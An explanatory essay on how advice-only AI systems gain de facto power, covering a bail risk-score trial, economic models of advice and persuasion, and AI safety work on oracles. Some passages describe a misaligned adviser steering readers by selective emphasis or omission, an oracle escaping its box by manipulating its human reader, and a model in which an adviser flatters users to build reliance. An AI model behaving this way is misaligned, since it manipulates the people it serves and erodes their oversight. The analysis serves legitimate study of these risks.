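# The de facto power of AI systems that only give advice

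## What it means for an adviser to have power

An advisory system is software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person makes the official decision. Judges use such systems at bail hearings, caseworkers when they receive a report about a child, clinicians when they read scans and soldiers when they choose targets. Officials and executives now ask language models about almost any subject. The software has no right to decide in any of these uses, so any de facto power it has comes from its influence on what people decide. Economists, psychologists, lawyers and AI safety researchers have all studied this influence, under different names and with methods suited to different questions.

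### A bail hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a person still in jail after an arrest usually has a hearing before a court commissioner within 48 hours. The commissioner can release the person on a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or demand cash bail, and can add conditions such as drug testing or an order to stay away from someone. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners in a randomly chosen share of these hearings also received a sheet with the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that statistically estimates the chance that a person will, for example, miss court or reoffend.

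*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the sheet contained two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for elevated risk of a violent offence. The inputs are age, the current charge and criminal history. A separate set of local rules, the Decision Making Framework, then converts the scores into a recommendation about release and supervision.

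The commissioner has formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. Greiner and colleagues state that it "rests always with the judge", and California Courts gives the same assurance in a public leaflet, *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*. Real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever has the right to make it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction for firms, where a boss may routinely approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes.

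Suppose the sheet recommends cash bail and the commissioner sets cash bail. This is agreement, which means only that the decision matches the recommendation. One commissioner has read the file and already meant to set cash bail. Another had overlooked a missed court date, notices the high score, goes back to the file and changes her mind. A third, tired after forty cases that morning, adopts the recommendation because it is there. Only the third shows deference, which means adopting a recommendation because it was given instead of making one's own judgement. The second made her own judgement, but the sheet still influenced her. Influence is the difference between what was decided with the advice and what would have been decided without it. The third commissioner may not have been influenced at all, if she would have set cash bail anyway.

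Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking. A commissioner shows it when she follows a score based on someone else's criminal record, or when she skips a police report that describes a threat because the violence flag is blank. A rubber stamp is a sign-off without any examination that could have changed the result. The override rate is the share of recommendations that the person responsible rejects or changes.

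### Why agreement is not influence

Suppose a judge follows a tool's advice in 90 of 100 cases but would have decided 85 of those 90 the same way without it. The tool therefore changed 5 decisions. The judge's override rate is 10 per cent, but it would be the same if the tool had changed none of the 90 decisions or all of them, so it does not show how much control the tool has.

In a second courtroom, a tool recommends cash bail in 100 cases where the judge, left alone, would have released everybody. The judge rejects 60 of the recommendations and follows 40. An auditor who had only the override records would conclude that the judge resists the tool's influence. Yet 40 people face cash bail who would otherwise have been released, which is eight times as many changed decisions as in the first courtroom.

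The arithmetic is the same in both courtrooms. If there are two options, and the advice never pushes a judge away from the option it recommends, then

influence = (rate of agreement with the advice) − (rate at which unaided decisions would have matched it).

In the first courtroom that is 90 − 85 = 5 per cent, and in the second 40 − 0 = 40 per cent. Court records supply the first term. Nobody can observe the second term in any single case, because the same hearing can't be held both with and without the sheet. A randomised trial gets round this by comparing groups of similar cases.

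Some judges may react against advice, in which case the subtraction gives only the net effect. If 12 decisions move toward the recommendation and 7 move away from it, the difference is 5, even though 19 decisions changed. Advice can also affect the amount of bail when a judge overrides it. A judge who would have set bail at $500 might see a recommendation of $5,000 and settle on $2,000, four times the original amount.

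The Dane County trial illustrates how shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The interim analysis by Greiner and colleagues covers 2,262 arrests from the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, roughly a fifth of the information they eventually expected, and they warn against firm conclusions. When the sheet indicated lower risk, commissioners who had it were less likely to require cash, or required less of it. The opposite was generally true when it indicated higher risk. The change was statistically significant "but mild". *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which also uses preliminary data from the trial, found "little overall impact" on decisions, but reported suggestive evidence that the score made decisions less harsh for women and stricter for men rated as risky.

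Greiner and colleagues found a much stronger effect on the spread of decisions, with bail types and amounts varying less in cases with the sheet than without it. A tool that pulls scattered decisions toward a common standard changes a fair number of them even if the average hardly moves. The sheet had this effect despite the substantial disagreement that a later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found between the judges' decisions and the recommendations.

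### Capability, power and the hard case of advice

Power concerns what someone or something could bring about, whereas influence concerns decisions that people have already made. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that debates about "superintelligence" conflate capability, roughly what a system can do, with power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They describe the common worry as a causal chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will keep rising. On their account, people who fear superintelligence have little hope of breaking the first link, and so rely on alignment, the effort to make powerful systems act in human interests. Kapoor and Narayanan instead want to break that link by letting systems become very capable while denying them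 power. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the systems, so that a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

How much power an adviser has depends on what counts as its environment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) distinguishes an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades from one that executes them. It also describes a scale from 0 to 1 for an agent's theoretical ability to influence its environment, on which systems that can only observe score near zero. However accurately the PSA predicts missed court dates, it cannot jail anyone itself. But if its environment includes the commissioner, a single digit on its score sheet can cause someone to spend a week in jail, and the PSA's place on the scale rises with the commissioner's readiness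 to follow it.

Advice is a hard case because nobody has granted the system any power, yet outcomes may track its output closely. Measuring the system's influence does not settle how much power it has either. Suppose two judges use a tool that recommends decisions. Each would have agreed with it unaided in 95 of 100 cases, and each changes their decision in the other 5 because of it. One judge reads every file, and in those 5 cases the recommendation led her to notice something she had missed. The other signs whatever the tool recommends. The tool's influence is 5 per cent in each courtroom. But if someone reversed the recommendations overnight, the careful judge would notice within a few cases, while the other would sign 100 reversed decisions. The second judge has given up real authority in all 100 cases, although the tool has so far changed only 5 of the outcomes.

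Kapoor and Narayanan recognise part of this problem. They are sceptical of requiring a person to review and approve every AI decision, because such review either becomes a formality or loses out to a cheaper, less safe arrangement. They prefer audits, monitoring and the security principle of "least privilege", which gives a system only the access its task requires. Audits carry over well to advisory systems, but least privilege does little to limit them, since an adviser's only privilege is that somebody reads its output. Kapoor and Narayanan also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, this matters little at the bail hearing, because a commissioner can follow the sheet without being persuaded or sacrificing any interest of her own.

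### Whose power it is

An adviser does not have power just because outcomes track its advice. What happens to a hospital patient tracks the reading on a thermometer, but the thermometer has no power over the patient. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, treats power as a relation between agents: A has power over B if A can get B to do things that B would not otherwise do. A can do this by affecting how B's life goes, changing B's options, or shaping B's beliefs and desires. Lazar uses "Automatic Authorities" to mean automated systems that serve to exercise power over people by substantially determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be.

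Lazar distinguishes between people exercising power through AI and an AI system exercising power itself. He offers a rough test for the second case. If A can substantially affect B, can do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control, then A very likely has power over B.

The bail score may well meet the first condition, but it fails the other two. Its weights are fixed, so the same record always yields the same number, and people can revise or withdraw it whenever they choose. If it shifts decisions, the power belongs to people. One candidate is the commissioner, who has power over the arrestee with or without the score. Others are the researchers who, with funding from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, chose the factors and weights used in every jurisdiction that has adopted the PSA. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* lists just four factors behind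 the score for missing court: a pending charge, a prior conviction, and recent and older failures to appear. The score does not take into account whether the person has a car or a sick parent.

Local officials also have influence, because they decide what a score leads to. The *PSA Scoring App*, the software that produces the report for the court, combines the scores with each jurisdiction's own table of release conditions. In a sample from Fresno County, scores of 1 and 2 lead to release on recognizance, and scores of 5 and 6 to release with pretrial services. Another county could attach a harsher recommendation to the same scores. If ten in every hundred arrestees score exactly 4, and a county moves its line for cash bail from 4 to 5, ten recommendations in every hundred change. If the judge follows every recommendation, ten decisions change too, even though the scores and the judge are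 the same.

Even the person who designs the layout of a report has some power over the decision. The behavioural design organisation ideas42 (2021) concluded from work on New York City's assessment that a redesigned report can increase judges' use of its recommendation and so reduce detention. That may be a good result, but it also means that a designer can affect who goes to jail.

Lazar's example is COMPAS, Northpointe's score for predicting reoffending. Northpointe's chief executive can influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions, for instance by choosing one definition of fairness over another. In the past, an individual could do this only through legislatures and courts. Lazar adds that a small effect on each of very many people may amount to a large power over all of them together. For example, a score that changed five decisions in a hundred would have a modest effect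 in one courtroom, but over 200,000 hearings it would change 10,000 decisions.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control as the ability to set goals and achieve them. It treats control as relative, so one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. A commissioner who always follows the sheet has in effect adopted the goals built into it, which are court attendance and no new arrests, while the county that drew up the framework still gets what it wanted. By this definition, people can lose some control through AI far short of superintelligence, and a nine-factor score on paper would be enough.

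A system with goals of its own could pursue them by adjusting its advice to its reader, stressing one fact for a sceptical judge and leaving out another for a hurried one, whereas a score of 4 stays the same whether or not the judge is inclined to ignore it. This is steering, which means moving a decision-maker toward the adviser's own goal by choosing what to say, leave out or stress. If the system were also misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those of the people it is meant to serve, neither the judge nor the county nor the vendor would be getting what they wanted.

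Whether present-day systems meet Lazar's test is open to dispute. Lazar calls chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users, arguing that their behaviour is learned rather than explicitly programmed and that they may operate at a speed and scale beyond their makers' effective control. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and counts AI as a societal actor alongside the state, enterprises and the people, with power that shows mostly in what people know and the stories they hear. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the provider. It calls relationships between people and AI "layered" because the provider shapes the conversation as a third party.

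Who holds the power depends largely on what counts as "effective" control. A provider has a great deal of control over a chatbot because it can retrain or withdraw it. But it cannot foresee what the chatbot will advise in each of millions of conversations, and it will not correct a slant it does not notice. In the case of the bail score, humans clearly hold the power. For language models, the answer probably depends on whether anyone is checking the advice, and on whether the system has stable goals at all, which is an empirical question.

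### Which evidence answers which question

Administrative records show how often decision-makers follow or override advice across large numbers of real decisions. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025), for example, examines how far New York City judges' decisions align with the city's release assessment. Alignment alone doesn't measure the assessment's influence, because judges might have made the same decisions without it.

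Field trials randomly withhold the advice to show what people decide without it when the stakes are real. But the results depend partly on how the trial is set up. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the tool in different ways, and measured how far the estimated effect moved from that in the original experiment.

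Laboratory experiments can test directly for automation bias by giving people deliberately wrong advice and recording who catches it. No court would allow this with real defendants, but the stakes in a laboratory are lower because a wrong answer sends nobody to jail. Surveys and usage logs show who consults a system and for what purpose, but seldom what they decided afterwards. Case reports can trace how a single decision went wrong and who took the blame, but they don't show how often such failures happen.

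Theoretical models describe what would follow if the adviser knew more than the decision-maker or wanted something else, and their conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. Statutes and rulings determine when a signature counts as a human decision, but this concerns formal authority, and a court may settle it without finding out who was really in control. Tests of safeguards measure whether a change in procedure, such as having judges write down their own view before they see the AI system's score, makes their decisions depend less on the score.

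## Economic models of an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker

A judge who signs whatever a tool recommends may be busy rather than negligent. Decades ago, economists studying human subordinates and experts showed that a decision-maker can have the full right to decide, reason without error, and still leave most outcomes to an adviser whose goals differ slightly from her own. How much control she gives up depends mostly on how hard it is for her to check the advice and on what the adviser can hide.

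### The incentive to stay informed

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a boss and a subordinate who must pick one project from several that look alike at the start. At least one would be a disaster, so neither will pick one at random. By making some effort, the boss has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the boss knows, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because a project that suits him is still better for her, on average, than no project. If neither knows, no project goes ahead.

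The subordinate therefore has real authority in a fraction (1 − E)e of cases. With E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, even though the boss could overrule him every time. She decides in 20 per cent of cases, and in the other 8 per cent nobody does anything.

How much the boss loses by relying on her subordinate's proposals depends on how well their interests match. In the simplest version of the model, a congruence parameter α gives the chance that both favour the same project. The boss overrules a proposal only if she knows the projects and prefers another one. If she knows them in 20 per cent of cases (E = 0.2) and α = 0.8, she overrules 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of proposals. A boss who studies 80 per cent of cases and whose subordinate shares her preference 95 per cent of the time also overrules 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 per cent, but she approves only 20 per cent of proposals blind,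 compared with 80 per cent for the first boss.

Good advice weakens the boss's reason to study the projects. If B is the value of her favourite project, she gets B when she knows which it is. When she doesn't, she can still expect αeB from her subordinate. Learning for herself is worth only the difference, and she keeps putting in effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings:

(1 − αe)B = marginal cost of E.

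Suppose α is 0.8 and a mediocre subordinate has e = 0.5. Knowing for herself is then worth 60 per cent of B to the decision-maker. If a subordinate with e = 0.9 replaces him, it is worth only 28 per cent. If the marginal cost of her effort is E times B, she cuts E from 0.6 to 0.28, and the subordinate's real authority rises from 20 per cent of cases to about 65. She ends up with his favourite instead of hers in 13 per cent of cases, up from 4. Yet her payoff, after subtracting the cost of her effort, rises from 0.58 of B to 0.76. Because she gains overall despite losing control, telling her to be more vigilant may not achieve much.

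Overload and urgency also increase a subordinate's influence, because they make it harder for the boss to investigate for herself. A human subordinate partly compensates by working harder when he expects her to interfere less. A risk score doesn't get worse when judges overrule it, so that half of Aghion and Tirole's trade-off largely disappears for software, but the boss is still tempted to stop investigating.

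Aghion and Tirole note that a boss who knows nothing can still protect herself if the subordinate can prove what a project is worth and she would rather have no project than a harmful one. She can refuse to sign until he has ruled the harmful one out. But he may not want to help her investigate further. If she learns enough to choose for herself, he can expect a fraction β of what his favourite project would bring him. If she stays ignorant, he finds that project and gets it with probability e. He therefore gains from making her investigation easier only if β is larger than e. When e is 0.9, their interests must be nearly identical for him to gain, so the more reliably an adviser finds its favourite project, the less it gains from a boss who can check.

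### Advice that nobody can verify

Some decisions are a matter of degree, like the amount of bail or the dose of a drug, and the adviser can't prove what he says. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this case, which economists now call cheap talk. The adviser sees the truth and sends a message that doesn't itself affect his payoff, and the decision-maker then acts.

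Suppose the right action for the decision-maker is a number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and her adviser always wants her to go 0.1 higher. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the action she takes and the one they wanted. Exact honesty can't last, because if she took his reports at face value, he would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2.

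Vague statements can survive. Let him report only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at x. When she hears "low" she picks the middle of that range, x/2, and when she hears "high" she picks (1 + x)/2. For him to report honestly on both sides of the line, he must be indifferent exactly on it, so the action he wants there has to lie halfway between her two responses:

x + 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = 0.3.

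She therefore chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the truth is 0.29, he would like her to choose 0.39. That is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he serves his own interest by truthfully saying "low".

A third message is impossible here. The same indifference condition makes each range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but only 1 is available. The derivation in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides by Dean (2017), implies that n messages are possible only if 2n(n − 1) times the bias is below 1. A bias of 0.01 therefore allows up to seven messages, while at a bias of 0.25 the adviser can convey nothing. Even when informative talk is possible, there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser babbles and the decision-maker ignores him.

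With two messages, her average loss is about 0.031, against 0.083 with no advice. If she let the adviser decide, he would always overshoot by 0.1 and her loss would be 0.01, about a third of her loss when she listens to him and decides herself. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) proved the general result that handing over the decision is better for the decision-maker than listening unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe the choice as one between losing information and losing control.

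Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a human signature as the safeguard, since a signature is often little more than a veto. Dessein's main finding, that the decision-maker does better by delegating the decision than by listening to advice, depends on the set-up. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* shows that the result reverses for some conflicts when the advice passes through a go-between with the opposite bias. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that it also reverses when there is a limit on how precisely the expert can learn the truth, which a county could imitate by giving its tool coarser data.

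Many advisory systems inform yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to detain or release someone. Sørensen, in *Accept or Reject*, finds that for such decisions an uninformed decision-maker who listens to the adviser gets the same outcome as one who hands over the decision, so formal authority makes no difference. The adviser recommends some unfavourable cases along with enough favourable ones that the decision-maker still does best by accepting them all. The stronger the adviser's bias, the more unfavourable cases the decision-maker accepts.

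### Persuasion without lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor could only talk, he would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would ignore him and acquit them all. In the model, the prosecutor instead chooses an investigation in advance, deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result.

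Among 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows all this, including that an incriminated defendant is guilty with a probability of exactly one half. In the model, she convicts when she is indifferent, so she convicts all 60.

The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. If she had ignored it and acquitted everybody, she would have been right in 70 of the 100 cases. With it, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70. A complete investigation would have made her right in all 100.

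Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that any such investigation can be replaced by an equivalent one that only recommends actions, and that the decision-maker always follows these recommendations. The prosecutor could replace his forensic report with a slip reading "convict" or "acquit", and a perfectly rational judge would never override it.

The example weighs a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally, which few judges would accept. If the judge requires 90 per cent certainty, the prosecutor can get only about three innocent people convicted along with the 30 guilty, for a total of 33 convictions. If he misjudges how much certainty she requires and keeps the original design, she convicts nobody. Robertson reworked the example for a judge who is especially averse to convicting the innocent, and finds that the prosecutor still benefits from persuasion even when this aversion is extreme,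 provided that he does not underestimate it.

It is hard to see how a human prosecutor could commit to an investigation before knowing what it will find, and then always report the result accurately. With software this is normal. Whoever sets the threshold at which a tool flags a family or a defendant has chosen, before any case arrives, how many innocent people it will flag along with the guilty. A court is in the same position as the judge in the model if it knows the tool's error rates, and is worse informed than she was if it doesn't.

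### What silence gives away

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom modeled an adviser who already has the facts and may withhold them, but whose disclosures can be verified. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this approach and cheap talk as the two main branches of the theory.

Suppose an adviser has a test result from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants the listener to think it is high. If advisers always stayed silent, the listener would assume the average, 3, so an adviser with a 4 or 5 would do better to show it. Silence would then imply a result of 3 or less, with an average of 2, so an adviser with a 3 would show it too. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so an adviser with a 2 would also show it. Only an adviser with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing it, so the listener can treat silence as a 1, and the adviser gains nothing by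 withholding results selectively.

This reasoning fails if the listener isn't sure the adviser has a result to disclose. Suppose half of all advisers have no test result. Advisers with a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent and be mistaken for them. A listener who reasons correctly will estimate that silent advisers average about 2.6, so an adviser with a 3 still prefers to disclose it, while one with a 1 is rated much higher than if it had disclosed.

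It also fails if the listener can't tell which way the adviser leans. If half of advisers want her to guess high and half want her to guess low, the first group hides 1s and 2s and the second hides 4s and 5s, so she can't tell from silence whether the result is low or high. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest (2022)* studies this kind of uncertainty and whether forcing an expert to reveal a bias would help the person advised. In the five-result example it would, because once she knew the adviser's bias, she could again infer the result from silence.

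A bail score is close to the first case. The sheet has fixed entries, so a commissioner would notice a blank. A chatbot's user has no such list. If the answer omits a drug interaction or a contrary ruling, the model may have missed it, treated it as irrelevant, or left it out because of a slant in its training. The user can't tell which, and usually doesn't know that anything was omitted.

### What plays the part of the adviser's interest

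Unlike these advisers, a risk score has no preferences, but its output can still differ systematically from what the court would choose with the same information. For many purposes, this gap has the same effect as a bias. It may come from a vendor's definition of success or a designer's choice of cut-off.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener can't correct for a known bias because the adviser responds by exaggerating more. A fixed score, by contrast, doesn't change in response, so if it runs 0.1 too high, a court with good records can subtract 0.1 and get the correct value. The strategic problem returns if somebody keeps adjusting the system based on how people react, for example a vendor that retrains it to raise the share of recommendations that users accept. A misaligned language model that reasoned about its reader would bring the problem back even if nobody adjusted it.

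For language models, Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, traces the adviser's interest to alignment training, in which a vendor fits a model to values such as honesty and harm avoidance before selling access to it. A customer can change the prompt and the workflow but not that training. Park tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama on 20 two-option business scenarios, and had them rank whose interests should count. The cleanest evidence comes from Llama, which Park could test before and after alignment. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to. Alignment also changed which stakeholders the model ranked highest, so it was not neutral between them.

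Park's figures suggest that a system quickly becomes more rigid as its preference strengthens. On a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, reversing the preference of a system that favours an option 90 per cent of the time takes a shift of 0.51, compared with 1.61 for one that favours it 99 per cent of the time. This rigidity differs from steering, because a rigid system need not tailor its words to the reader. It isn't always a fault, since some of these limits exist to block harmful advice. But an executive who follows such a system may be carrying out a vendor's priorities without knowing what they are.

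### How well people do the reasoning

The judge in *Bayesian Persuasion* knows every error rate and correctly applies Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, which few real users could do. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested a common version of these communication games in a laboratory. Participants responded to the rules in the direction theory predicts, but not always by the predicted amount. Some senders revealed too much when information was verifiable and too little when it wasn't. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, people who knew an expert was biased toward one option discounted a recommendation for it, but only partly.

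A designer of advice also has to guess how sophisticated the audience is. *The Economics of Advice (2011)* models this problem in retail finance, where an adviser doesn't know whether the investor will see through him. In the five-result example, a listener who never asks why the adviser is silent keeps assuming the result is a 3, so the adviser can conceal a 1 or a 2 by saying nothing.

Misjudging the adviser's quality matters even in the simplest model, because Aghion and Tirole's boss chooses her effort according to what she believes αe to be. On the cost curve used above, if she believes it is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, she studies 10 per cent of cases instead of the 40 per cent that would be best for her. She also sees few of the cases that could correct her belief, because she finds out what she has missed only when she studies a case.

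### Dividing decisions and checking between people and AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm that has both an employee and an AI system. In a reversal of the usual worry, the AI serves the firm and the employee has a separate agenda, like a truck driver who wants to route the trip past a friend's town. E is now the probability that the AI identifies the firm's best option, which it does without effort. The employee finds the options with probability e and has to work to do so.

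The employee makes less effort as the AI improves, even if the employee keeps the final say, because they can fall back on the AI's suggestion. Effort falls further if the AI decides. The table uses one of the paper's cost functions, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, and shows the firm's payoff as a share of the value of its best option.

| AI's chance of finding the best option | Effort, employee decides | Firm's payoff | Effort, AI decides | Firm's payoff |
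|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.80 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The firm in Athey and colleagues' model is worse off with a free, unbiased AI that is right half the time than with no AI, whoever decides. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the firm benefits from having it and does best to let it decide. Between these levels of reliability, the firm may prefer a less reliable system than it could have, solely to keep its employees working hard. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic AI", biased toward options that employees dislike, so that they work harder to avoid getting its suggestion. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations have to change how they motivate people once AI does part of the job. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) similarly find, in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial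 Intelligence*, that people will leave some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

Checking an advisory system's output is often the effort that matters most. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and then check the result. The worker has no automation bias and knows exactly how good the AI is. The problem comes from incentives, because the employer loses more from a failure than the worker does.

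In their illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, and is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. Using the AI unchecked lowers the worker's expected reward by 1.4, but if doing the task by hand takes effort worth 2, the worker still gains 0.6 by delegating it. The employer, who gains 14 from success and loses 12 from failure, ends up 2.0 worse off. A worker five times as good at spotting errors, with everything else equal, chooses to check, catches 42 per cent of them and succeeds 76 per cent of the time, which leaves the employer slightly better off than without the AI.

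The switch from one way of working to another is abrupt. A poor checker does everything by hand if the effort is equivalent to slightly less than 1.4 in reward, and hands over everything unchecked if it is slightly more. Improving the AI can therefore make results worse. If the effort is equivalent to 1.2 and the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time, a poor checker does the work by hand and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 67 per cent, handing over the work lowers the worker's expected reward by only 1.12, which is less than the effort saved. The worker then hands it over, and the success rate drops to 67 per cent.

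## Whether a system that only talks can gain control over time

The bosses and workers in these economic models decide how much to rely on an adviser whose quality they know or can estimate. Over months or years, reliance can also change without anyone deciding to change it, because each piece of advice affects how closely a person examines the next. AI safety researchers have worried about this since they first proposed making a powerful AI safe by letting it only answer questions.

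### The oracle and its reader

An AI system that can only answer questions is called an oracle. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Limiting a system to answering questions is a form of boxing, which restricts what a system can reach instead of trying to perfect its goals. Even a system with the wrong goals should do little harm if it has no robots, bank account or network connection.

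*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and finds considerable problems with them. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. One problem it discusses is social engineering, in which the system manipulates people into doing what it can't do itself. The person who reads its answers has a bank account and a network connection, which the system lacks. Bostrom returned to oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the human reader has remained the proposal's best-known weak point.

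Later designs are meant to limit what an oracle can gain from its reader. A counterfactual oracle chooses each answer as if nobody would read it, so it has nothing to gain from manipulation. This works for questions such as next month's rainfall, which the answer can't affect, but it suits advice poorly, because advice is meant to change what the reader does. A low-bandwidth oracle can send only a small amount of information, such as a choice from a short list. That leaves little room for persuasion, but the oracle can still influence its reader. The Dane County bail sheet changed some decisions even though it conveyed about as little information as an adviser can.

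### From good advice to lost control

Another argument reaches a similar conclusion without any manipulation. It has five steps, and there is something to say against each.

1. People can ignore advice, so an adviser starts with no control. This is true of a single exchange, but may stop being true in any useful sense later. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone. The driver is still free to ignore the assistant but has nothing to put in its place.

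2. People follow good advice. So does any competent person in charge, however, and it need not cost them any control. People also push back when they feel pressured. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, counts this reaction, which psychologists call reactance, among the social mechanisms that could redirect the spread of AI.

3. Following advice reduces checking and, eventually, skill. Aghion and Tirole's boss does study fewer projects when her subordinate improves, but she is better off for it, and she can go back to studying them if he gets worse. That defence assumes that she would notice and would still know how. Whether professionals really lose skills in this way is an empirical question, and the most direct evidence on it comes from medicine.

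4. Competitors who follow the advice win. But if every firm can buy the same adviser, following it gives none of them an advantage over the others. A regulator can also require all of them to check.

5. Control therefore passes to the adviser while the titles stay with people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone doesn't establish this. People may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A board that could switch to another vendor next quarter has delegated a lot and perhaps lost very little.

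The step about competition matters most because it explains why people who see the danger might carry on anyway. Suppose a firm makes 100 decisions a month on an AI system's advice. Reviewing them properly costs $1,000 per decision and catches two errors a month that would each have cost the firm $30,000. The firm spends $100,000 to save $60,000, so a rival that approves everything without review is $40,000 a month better off. If each error would also cost people outside the firm $50,000, the reviews are worth $160,000 a month to society, well above their cost, but no firm in a highly competitive market can afford them.

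This is a kind of market failure with familiar remedies, such as making the firm pay for the harm it causes outsiders. With full liability, each error would cost the firm $80,000, and reviewing would save it money. So competition makes unchecked deference likely when the damage falls on others or shows up too late to be traced to whoever signed off, but it doesn't make it inevitable.

### An adviser that builds reliance

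Oberman, a mathematician, has turned the driver's slide into a model. He writes ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Everyone ignores an adviser with ε = 0, while an adviser with ε = 1 is in effect acting through the person. After each message, reliance changes according to the rule

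next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε is the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so growth slows as that share shrinks. If η is 0.1 for every message and nothing fades, reliance goes from 0 to 10 per cent, then 19, then 27, and passes 87 per cent after 20 messages. If 5 per cent of reliance also fades in each round, it levels off at two thirds.

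The adviser controls η through what it says. It can answer as helpfully as possible, which in the model builds no reliance, or it can "cultivate" with a flattering or engaging message that is slightly less useful. Its reward is the user's approval, which cultivating immediately lowers by c. But Oberman assumes that users who already rely on the adviser second-guess it less and rate it higher, which adds α times ε to its approval in every round. By cultivating a user who starts with no reliance, the adviser therefore loses c now and gains αη in each later round.

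Whether the investment pays depends on the adviser's patience, γ, which is how much the next round counts relative to the current one. If reliance doesn't fade, the later gains add up to αη(γ + γ² + γ³ + …), or αηγ/(1 − γ). That is more than c when

γ > c/(αη + c).

If reliance fades, the adviser has to be more patient, because the c in the denominator becomes c(1 − δ). In Oberman's main example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, so the threshold is about 0.91. An adviser with a γ of 0.9 always gives plain, helpful answers. With a γ of 0.95, it sends 64 cultivating messages in a row, until about 47 per cent of the user's behaviour follows its advice. It then goes back to plain answers because too little independent behaviour is left to justify more cultivation. With a γ of 0.99, it continues until reliance reaches about 90 per cent.

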